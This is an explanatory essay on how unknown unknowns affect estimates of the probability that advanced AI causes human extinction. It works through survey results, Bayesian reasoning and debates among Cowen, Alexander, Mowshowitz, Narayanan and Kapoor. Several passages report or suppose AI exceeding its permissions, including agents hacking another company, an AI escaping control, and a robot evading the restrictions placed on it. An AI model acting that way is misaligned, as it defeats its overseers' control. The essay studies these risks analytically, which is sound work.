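# Unknown unknowns and estimates of the danger of advanced AI

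## What unknown unknowns are and why they matter to estimates of AI risk

An unknown unknown is a factor that affects an outcome but that the person estimating the outcome has not thought of. Unknown unknowns matter to the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because many people now estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Each of them works from a list, written down or not, of ways the catastrophe could happen and things that could prevent it, and no such list is complete. Some people see this as a reason to think AI is less dangerous than the estimates suggest. Their critics answer that the missing items could just as well be dangers.

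A known unknown, by contrast, is a gap that the person is aware of. Suppose a traveller is driving to the airport. He knows that he does not know how heavy the traffic will be, so he leaves half an hour early. It has not occurred to him that the airline moved to a different terminal last week, or that his flight will leave an hour late because the incoming aircraft is delayed. Both facts are unknown unknowns for him, though not for the airline's staff. The new terminal makes him more likely to miss the plane, while the delay makes him less likely to miss it. As soon as a friend asks him which terminal he needs, the terminal becomes a known unknown.

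Risk specialists often use a narrower definition. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft to AI systems. It sorts risks by whether the assessor is aware of them and whether the assessor understands them. Sudden jumps in what a system can do count as known unknowns. Unknown unknowns are "unexpected or unforeseeable risks", and the paper advises leaving an ample buffer for them. That definition covers the new terminal but not the late aircraft. It therefore assumes that unknown unknowns can only raise an estimate, whereas the wider definition allows them to raise or lower it.

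### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe, and how likely they think it is

In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the danger of advanced AI, says that AI companies are trying to build AI "far smarter than all humans" and that nobody knows how to do so safely. An AI system given a goal may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach it. In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If such systems became much more capable and had been given more control over the economy and warfare, people might be unable to correct a wrong goal.

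A route is a specific sequence of events by which AI would cause a catastrophe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: a superintelligent system tricks a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, objects in the same report that such work depends on sequence, temperature and order, and would more likely fail than succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation, since scattered groups of people might outlive their institutions. An argument for extinction therefore needs a further mechanism that reaches these groups, unlike an argument for a permanent loss of control.

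Published probabilities vary widely, partly because the questions differ. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the group's newest survey, published in September 2026. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* answered a question about mass death under two scenarios, a slow one where AI remains a capable assistant and a rapid one where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts using a definition very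 close to the one at the head of this section, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the estimates of three individual researchers.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
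| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which over 10% of people die within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Nordic researchers and experts (Omni) | Extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some think too little is known to say |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*) | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
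| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (same source) | Extinction, no stated deadline | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (same source, citing a press report) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The AI Impacts figure needs some care, because the answers were already more than 18 months old when the group published them, only one in ten of the people it invited replied, and the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The median was 5% in 2023. Wording seems to explain little of the disagreement among respondents, since four versions of the question drew similar answers in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio's account, which pools three versions of the question. Long discussion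 may not reduce the disagreement much either. In a 2023 study, sceptical forecasters and worried specialists debated for eight weeks and barely changed their views.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked and what "catastrophic" means. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was around 50%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Although this sounds worse than most of the estimates in the table, the threshold for catastrophe was far lower, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

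Asking chatbots will probably not settle how large the risk is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question, and the typical answer was 10%. The agreement is weak evidence that this figure is right, because such models learn from text written by people, who have widely quoted the AI Impacts survey.

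### Probability as a degree of belief

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. One reader may take that phrase to mean 2% and another 40%. A number removes this ambiguity. An estimate of 10% expresses a degree of belief, meaning that the person is as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. It is easy to misread as an observed frequency, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligent machines from which to calculate one.

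Two people can therefore assign different probabilities to the same claim without either making an arithmetic mistake. But each person's probabilities for a set of rival possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must add up to 100%, and each person must use a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, to update them on new evidence.

A homeowner finds a damp patch on her ceiling. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the cause is a leaking pipe and a 30% chance that it is a leaking roof. She leaves 20% for "something else", because she isn't a builder and houses go wrong in ways she has never heard of. This last entry, the catch-all, covers every cause she hasn't named. The three figures are her priors, the probabilities she holds before she sees a given piece of evidence.

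Then a week passes without rain, and the patch grows. She estimates that the probability of growth in a dry week is 80% if a pipe is leaking and only 10% if the roof is leaking. For the catch-all, she settles on 35%. She multiplies each prior by the matching figure, and the results add up to 50%. She then divides each result by that total to get her posteriors, the probabilities she should hold now that she has the evidence.

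| Cause | Prior | Chance of growth in a dry week | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipe | 50% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Leaking roof | 30% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Something else | 20% | 35% | 7% | 14% |

There is a shorter way to the 80%. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the pipe is leaking, the chance of growth is 80%. If it is not, the other two causes share the remaining 50% of her belief and account for 3% + 7% = 10% of growth between them, so the chance is 10/50, or 20%. The ratio is 80/20 = 4. The rule is then:

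posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her odds began at 50 to 50, or 1. Multiplying them by the ratio of 4 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A ratio below 1 would have lowered her confidence that the pipe was the cause, and a ratio of exactly 1 would have left it unchanged. For example, the ratio would be 1 if a neighbour pointed out that her damp patch was brown, but damp patches turn brown whatever their cause.

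If she had left the catch-all out of this sum and divided her belief between pipe and roof in the same 50 to 30 ratio, the dry week would have raised her confidence in the pipe to 93% (40/43). She would have been more confident only because her list was shorter. The catch-all is also the hardest row to fill in. She can ask a plumber how leaking pipes behave, but the 35% describes the behaviour of causes she cannot name.

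Someone who has an estimate of AI risk and then hears an argument from unknown unknowns is in her position. The estimate is the prior, and the argument has to supply a reason to move it. The AI case is more complicated than the ceiling because its list has two catch-alls, one for threats that nobody has thought of and one for safeguards that nobody has thought of.

### Three arguments and their mirror images

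People who say that the unknowns make AI less dangerous may be making any of three arguments, and they often switch between them. For each one, an opposite argument starts from the same kind of ignorance and leads to the conclusion that AI is more dangerous, or at least that there is less reason to feel reassured.

(a) *Nobody has named a convincing route to catastrophe, so the risk is low.* Scripps News reports that some people in AI reject the warnings partly because the details are so sparse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove. Argument (a) assumes that if nobody can describe a threat convincingly, it is unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rejects this assumption, arguing that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being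 improbable. The opposite argument is that nobody has named a convincing way to keep control of machines smarter than people, so the risk is high. Scher's remark that nobody knows how to build them safely comes close to it.

(b) *Something nobody has thought of may prevent the catastrophe, so the risk is lower than the estimate.* This covers only safeguards that are missing from the list. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. They could allow for that safeguard in their forecasts, so it is not an unknown unknown for them. The opposite argument is that something nobody has thought of may cause the catastrophe, so the risk is higher than the estimate. In IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate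 whose work underlies much of modern AI, names viruses and cyberattacks and then speaks of "countless other ways". Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system, unlike a turbine, may itself discover ways to fail that its designers missed.

(c) *The future is unpredictable, so no specific disaster is likely.* The coming decades could go in so many ways that any one detailed story about them seems unlikely. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over this kind of reasoning in 2023. The same reasoning would also make any specific happy outcome unlikely, including one in which people stay in charge. Others accept that the future is unpredictable but draw neither conclusion. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," says Hinton, who nonetheless finds 10% within a decade not unreasonable, while some of the Nordic researchers would not give a figure.

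The three arguments concern different parts of the homeowner's calculation. Argument (a) offers evidence that people have looked for a route and have not found a convincing one, and the strength of that evidence depends on a likelihood ratio. Argument (b) is about what a catch-all category contains. Argument (c) is about the priors, or how to divide belief among possible futures before considering any particular evidence. A good reply to one argument may not answer the other two.

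## First, establish which argument is being made

It can be hard to tell which of these arguments someone is making. In March 2023 Tyler Cowen published an essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, about the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Scott Alexander complained that he couldn't work out the strong version of Cowen's case, so he answered three versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who writes about AI, replied to the essay passage by passage.

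### What Cowen argued

Cowen (2023) begins by saying that most Americans alive today have never experienced truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring it. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what would follow. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still choose to have it, and he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm.

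He concludes that people should not argue with predictions of doom on the predictors' terms. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response," he writes, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He does support work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he has funded some of it.

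Cowen also offers an explanation of why thoughtful people talk themselves into alarm. Destroying things is easier than creating them, he argues, so a story that ends in destruction is easy to tell, whereas a story in which society adapts has many parts, and nobody can describe in advance how they will fit together. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer he goes on. This is a claim about bias, and it may well be true of some people. It would be a reason to discount an estimate reached by telling stories, though Cowen doesn't indicate how large the discount should be. Mowshowitz replies that he almost never hears worried people reason in this way. His own worry is that people will lose control to systems cleverer and faster than they are, whatever those systems then create or destroy.

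The essay ends with a case for going ahead. A critic might ask whether Cowen would board a plane while radically uncertain that it could land. Cowen answers that the long period of stability is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option, and that if America holds back, China will shape the technology instead. He returned to the theme in a March 2026 article for The Free Press on how to lose the AI arms race. This is an argument about what to do, and someone could accept all of it without changing their estimate of the danger. Mowshowitz illustrates this with figures he does not endorse. If everyone dies with 50% probability when America builds the technology quickly and with 75% probability when China builds it, then America should go first, but the danger is still 50%.

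### Low base rates and missing proof

In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution), Alexander accuses Cowen of inferring that because nobody can predict what will happen, things will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless.

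One way to rescue Cowen's argument is to appeal to a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. Humanity has survived everything so far, so only a strong argument could justify moving far from "very unlikely", and there are no strong arguments when everything is this uncertain. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the base rate of human extinction as zero and concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this can't be right. New evidence multiplies the prior odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so a person who started from zero would have to stay there even if machines had already killed most of the people he knew.

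A more careful person would start from a low figure, but that figure depends on which cases he thinks are comparable. Alexander offers two sets. The first is about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. The second is about a dozen times when an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, such as *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and he says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time. A textbook rule for estimating a probability from a short record adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species.

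Rationalist bloggers call this "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of cases that someone treats as comparable. The species record is doubtful as history because a species can also disappear by evolving into its successor. The invention record has a different weakness, which is that printing presses and steam engines could not make plans of their own. Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI is more like a tool or a rival species, so neither side can settle it by citing a base rate. Cowen's comparison with the printing press treats AI as a tool, but his essay does not argue for doing so. Mowshowitz objects that AI is "not only a tool".

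Cowen can also be read as saying that a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander compares this with the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no study showing that the virus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it could, though there was also no evidence it couldn't. He says people have to make a best guess when proof is missing. An untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't, but there is no similar record for starships.

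This reading fits the essay badly, since Cowen calls extinction distant but never calls it impossible. A weaker version fits what he said two months later on the EconTalk podcast. According to the episode description reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case for their concerns". That is close to argument (a), which treats the lack of a convincing route to catastrophe as evidence that the risk is low. His essay makes a different argument. If nobody can foresee the future, nobody could have produced a convincing route even if the danger were real, so the lack of one would show very little.

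### Why counting possible futures fails

Cowen's words best fit the argument that there are a great many possible futures and extinction is only one of them. Alexander applies this argument to the starship. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or they might want to buy some uranium and leave. By this reasoning, if he can think of 100 possibilities and the aliens kill everybody in only one, the chance of that is 1%.

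This calculation relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle works well for dice, because a die has six faces that are physically alike. But the number of possible futures with AI, and so the probability given to each, depends on how we divide them. Suppose someone takes the list of 100 and splits the lethal entry into ten by method, such as a virus, an attack on the food supply or a war. The list now has 109 entries, ten of them lethal, and the chance of death has risen to about 9% without any new evidence.

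| How someone divides the future | Catastrophic entries | All entries | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 futures, one of them catastrophic | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| The same, with the catastrophic one divided into ten | 10 | 109 | 9% |
| The same 100, with each harmless one divided into two | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Extinction, survival without control, or survival with control | 2 | 3 | 67% |

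Alexander points out that the entries on such lists are not equally specific. One of his entries is an alien whose religion requires it to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, and this surely deserves less weight than "the aliens want to study us". Splitting a scenario into variants should also split its probability. If the lethal entry had a probability of 1%, its ten variants would share that 1%. But the 1% has to come from some knowledge about aliens, or about AI, and not from the length of the list.

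Cowen is right that any detailed story is unlikely. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) recounts *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons. Each detail makes the story less likely to happen exactly as written. But a catastrophe could come about in many different ways, and many unlikely stories can add up to a likely result, just as a person is unlikely to die on any particular date but certain to die on some date.

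Mowshowitz bases his reply on this difference between the details and the result. Someone who watched people master fire could not have foreseen the steam engine, but might reasonably have predicted that people would dominate the Earth. Similarly, Mowshowitz expects that machines with superior intelligence, which can copy themselves and pursue goals, will by default take control of the future. He thinks this could happen in many ways, whereas a good outcome requires particular things to go right. If he is correct, catastrophe deserves a large share of the total probability, however anyone divides it up. But his claims about AI need to be supported by evidence about AI.

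At one point Mowshowitz tries to make the argument without such evidence. He says a truly agnostic person should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds and their values, and would see no reason to expect things to go well. Like the starship calculation in reverse, counting arrangements of matter would put the danger close to 100%, and it fails for the same reason that counting stories fails to show that the danger is 1%. Engineers train a system, test it and try to correct what they dislike, rather than picking a mind at random from all possible minds. The disagreement is over whether this will be good enough.

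### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander argues that someone who is totally uncertain whether a claim is true should give it a 50% chance. His example is the question "are bloxors greeblic?", put to a person who has no idea what either word means. Anyone who gives a different figure must be relying on some knowledge and should say what it is. So if Cowen were as ignorant as he claims, he should put the chance of extinction at 50% and could not call it distant.

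The rule has the same defect as the list of 100 aliens. Suppose every bloxor is either greeblic, plimmish or drundic, and never more than one of these. A person who knows nothing else is totally uncertain about each, so by Alexander's rule he should give each a probability of 50%. The probabilities then add up to 150%, which is impossible. The last two rows of the table show the same problem for AI, where dividing the future in two gives 50% and dividing it in three gives 67%.

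The rule of answering 50% is a harmless convention for the question about bloxors, because someone who has never heard of bloxors can only divide the possibilities into yes and no. But everyone who argues about AI already knows several ways to divide its future, and the rule gives different numbers depending on which one they use, so total uncertainty supports 50% no better than it supports 1%.

Alexander's demand for a specific case is more robust, and it applies to him too. In the same post he puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and says he has thought about it a lot, but he does not explain his reasoning there. Pinker reports that Alexander has since given a figure of 20% in *My AI Opinions*. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, but they would have to be about AI, because ignorance alone is no reason to prefer 20% to 33%.

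He treats uncertainty more carefully when he forecasts dates. In the same 2026 post he leaves a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will not arrive until after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, October 2026) argues that progress in AI will level off at some point but that nobody has a compelling reason to place that point just below human ability. By the same standard, not knowing where the limit lies is no reason to place it above human ability. Alexander supports placing it there with evidence that Pinker can dispute, namely that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last.

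### What Cowen has said since

Cowen's later statements sound less agnostic. *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit, May 2025) predicts that AI could bring unprecedented flourishing along with a crisis over what it means to be a person. According to a summary of one of his talks, *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026), he expects no mass unemployment and a rise in economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, because human bottlenecks will hold AI back. He has not exactly contradicted himself, since he allowed in 2023 that people can make imperfect short-term forecasts. But a forecast of half a percentage point of extra growth implies a definite view of how AI will develop. If that view is his reason for thinking extinction unlikely, then the argument to examine is his case for the bottlenecks.

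Cowen tried another approach in *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), a reply to the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers had written that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small but real chance that it kills everyone, and that betting against the stock market would therefore be pointless. Cowen replied that worriers could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, contracts that pay out if prices fall, and keep the rest of their money invested. He argued that many of the bad scenarios pass through a crisis in which the puts would pay out well before everyone died. Few worriers buy them, and he suspects that deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all".

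This argument does not depend on unknown unknowns. It treats the worriers' behaviour as evidence about what they believe, and its strength depends on whether sincere worriers would buy puts. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, suggests that many would not. The investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly to bet on rising prices, for example by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy before any catastrophe, and investors can profit only from that part of the forecast. If sincere and insincere worriers would both avoid puts, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Cowen's point about an intermediate crisis has some force against people who expect one, but much less against those who fear a sudden loss of control. Even if he is right about what the worriers secretly believe, they could be mistaken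 about AI.

### "The number is low" and "no number is justified"

Cowen's essay conflates the claim that nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is with the claim that a catastrophe is too unlikely to deserve much weight. These claims do not fit well together, because someone who thinks no number is justified has no grounds for telling a person who estimates 10% that the figure is too high.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that no number is justified, at least as a basis for government policy. They consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is much like extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers use one to estimate how often large asteroids strike, based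 on the thousands of small impacts on record, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Expert estimates of the danger vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave answers so low that they are hard to distinguish from zero on a chart.

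We also can't tell from a track record whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other gives the same answers except that she never goes below 1%, so she rates a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck obscures the difference between them. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, they would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

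The example shows that exaggeration could go unnoticed, but not that the published estimates are exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor give some reasons to suspect that they are, such as that people who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, but find these less persuasive. They don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good principle for making laws, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. A forecaster who says one in a million has no better reference class, theory or track record than one who says 10%.

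Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty cuts both ways, and asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The claim about restrictions could still be true, since a person can know that seat belts make driving safer without knowing how likely a crash is. But it needs its own argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor promise for a later essay.

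If their case persuades someone whose estimate is 10%, he should stop treating the figure as a measurement. He might give a range instead, say from 1% to 30%, and be readier to change his mind given new evidence. Their case gives him no reason to lower his estimate to 1% or raise it to 50%.

### Questions to ask

Because one person may make several of these arguments in a single conversation, it helps to put these questions to each claim separately.

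1. What figure would you put in place of mine? Someone who answers "none" is attacking the precision of the estimate, and has given no reason to raise or lower it.
2. Are you telling me how likely a catastrophe is, or what we should do about it? "China will build it anyway" may be a good reason to carry on, but it doesn't make the technology safer.
3. Would you change your mind if somebody published a convincing route tomorrow? If so, this is argument (a), and it matters how hard people have looked and whether they would have recognised a real route.
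4. Suppose that a route does exist. Do you still expect something that nobody has thought of to block it? That is argument (b), and the person should explain why the things nobody has thought of would include more safeguards than threats.
5. Would you be equally doubtful about a happy future if I described it in the same detail? Someone who says yes is making argument (c), that no specific future is likely, and this leaves the total probability of catastrophe where it was. Someone who says no must think that happy futures are more likely for some other reason, and can be asked what it is.

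## Decide how much it counts that nobody has named a convincing route

People who say that a convincing route would change their mind are treating the lack of one as evidence. It is easy to overstate this lack, because people have proposed plenty of routes. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* appeared as early as 2016. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) covers four kinds: malicious use of AI, races between companies and between armies, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that go rogue. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), arguments about outright extinction mostly concern two routes, a pathogen created with AI's help and an AI that escapes human control. Some sceptics accept that a route could exist. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely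 but "not an impossibility".

Two people who say that none of these routes is convincing may doubt different things. One may doubt that the method would kill everybody, while the other accepts that it would but doubts that an AI could carry it out or would ever try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the steps of a route as separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, research on accidents supports the claim that a local failure can spread through connected systems, but that is much weaker than the claim that humanity could never recover. Anyone who asks for a convincing route should say which step they doubt, because a team that has searched hard for ways to kill everyone may have learned nothing about what goals AI systems will have.

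### What a failed search is worth

A woman has lost her passport and thinks there is a 20% chance that she left it in the car. She looks and doesn't see it. How much this should lower her confidence that it is in the car depends on how well she looked. If the passport was there, a glance through the window might have had a 10% chance of revealing it, a look over the seats 50%, and emptying the car 90%.

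Of 1,000 people in her position, 200 would have the passport in the car. If all 1,000 look over the seats, 100 of those 200 find it. Of the 900 people who find nothing, 100 still have the passport in the car, so the probability that it is there falls from 20% to about 11% (100/900). A glance through the window would have lowered it only to 18% (180/980), and emptying the car to 2% (20/820).

The general rule uses p for the prior probability that the thing is there, and d for the detection chance, the probability that the search would have found it if it was:

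probability after a failed search = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the share of cases in which the thing is there and the search misses it. The denominator is the share of cases in which the search finds nothing. For AI, p is the probability that a real route exists, and d is the probability that somebody would have found and published it.

| Prior | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
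| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

Every figure in the table is lower than the prior on its row. People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but this is true only of a search that had no chance of succeeding. Any other failed search counts for something, though perhaps for very little. (Philosophers of religion have a similar dispute about whether our failure to see a reason for terrible suffering shows that God has none.)

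The passport example has so far assumed that nobody mistakes something else for the passport. A false alarm about AI would be a published route that convinced people but would not work. This could easily happen, since nobody can safely test a route. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 30%, whether or not a real route exists. If there is a real route, silence requires that people miss it and are not fooled by a wrong one. With d at 50%, the chance of that is 50% × 70% = 35%. If there is no real route, the chance of silence is 70%. The likelihood ratio is 35/70, or one half, the same as without false alarms, so the 20% still falls to 11%.

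False alarms do weaken the evidence from a successful search. On the same figures, finding a convincing route would raise the 20% only to about 35%, rather than to certainty. False alarms weaken the evidence from an unsuccessful search only if they are more common when no real route exists. If wrong routes turned up 30% of the time when no real route existed, and never when one did, an unsuccessful search would lower the 20% to 15%.

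A route can exist without any AI ever taking it, so p is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the danger at 10%. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that a workable route exists, and a 50% chance that AI would follow it if it does. Ben is 90% sure that a route exists, but sees only an 11% chance that AI would follow it. Both then learn of a search that found no route but had a 50% chance of finding one if it existed. Anna's estimate falls to 5.6%, while Ben's falls only to 9.1%. Ben's changes less because his optimism rests mainly on his expectation that AI won't try or that people will stop it.

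### The chess argument

People who worry about AI often compare humans facing machines that can out-think them to a beginner playing a grandmaster. The beginner would have to be a much stronger player to name the move that will beat him, so it would be silly for him to conclude that he is safe because he can't name it. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy prefers a comparison with dogs. If a dog could tell you how its owner might kill it, it would talk about biting, because biting is what it knows. People talk about viruses for the same reason. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of Ke Jie, one of the greatest human Go players, who said after playing the program AlphaGo Master that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go".

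The chess argument is right that a beginner's failure to see how a grandmaster will beat him should not reassure him, since he had almost no chance of seeing it. But he expects to lose because beginners nearly always lose to grandmasters, not because he failed to see how. There is no such record for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The argument can therefore cancel the reassurance that someone takes from the lack of a convincing route, but it gives no reason to raise the estimate of danger above where it stood before.

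It also assumes that a winning move exists, which is the point in dispute. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent. Even in chess, a grandmaster starting with only a king and a pawn would lose to an ordinary club player. An AI starts with whatever access people have given it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that superhuman intellect alone does not establish a danger, because the effects also depend on resources, authority and safeguards. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, observe that the rules of chess are an accurate model of chess but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

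Some differences from chess make the real contest harder for the weaker side. A grandmaster has to wait for his turn and obey the rules. Kovarik and colleagues describe a robot that its makers have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could rub out the chalk, or talk somebody into doing a job for it outside. Any restriction people put on an AI is part of the world the AI can act on. Still, these are reasons to think about access and safeguards in particular cases, and the chess comparison helps little with that.

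### Routes that need new science

A search can only cover what the searchers understand. Nielsen tells how Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy was an expert, but the bomb did not work like the explosives he knew. Kovarik and colleagues make the same point about AI, noting that people do not fully understand fundamental physics and have not worked out everything that follows from the laws they do know.

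Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether there could be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to end the world that people don't yet know enough to find. One of his examples is from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, where a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature freezes every ocean it touches. People sometimes tell Nielsen that no such ice can exist, because the water in the oceans has been through so many arrangements that the ice would have formed by now. He finds this only partly reassuring. It is a good reason not to expect the ice to form by accident in the next thousand years. But chance is unlikely ever to produce even a moderately complicated crystal, so the ice's absence is only weak evidence that nobody could design it. The oceans amount to an enormous search with a high chance of detecting simple crystals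 and almost no chance of detecting complicated ones.

Nielsen's intuition is that such recipes exist and that a superintelligence could find them. He says quite a few imaginative scientists he has spoken to consider them plausible. This is weak evidence, as he half admits when he warns that a compelling story need not be true. He also concedes that even a superintelligence might not find the recipes for a very long time.

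Scientific proof may be even harder to find. Kovarik and colleagues consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an arbitrarily powerful AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Without taking a position on whether it is true, they ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test the usual argument for it. The model would have to represent human wellbeing as complicated, because giving the AI one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" would leave out the difficulty. It would also need a world that the AI could take apart for resources, outcomes that represent extinction, and ways around the restrictions that people impose. Each of these makes the model harder to solve. Experiments are the alternative, but they may require building more and more powerful AI. So the danger might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", in which case the lack of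 a proof would be only weak evidence that it isn't real.

### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

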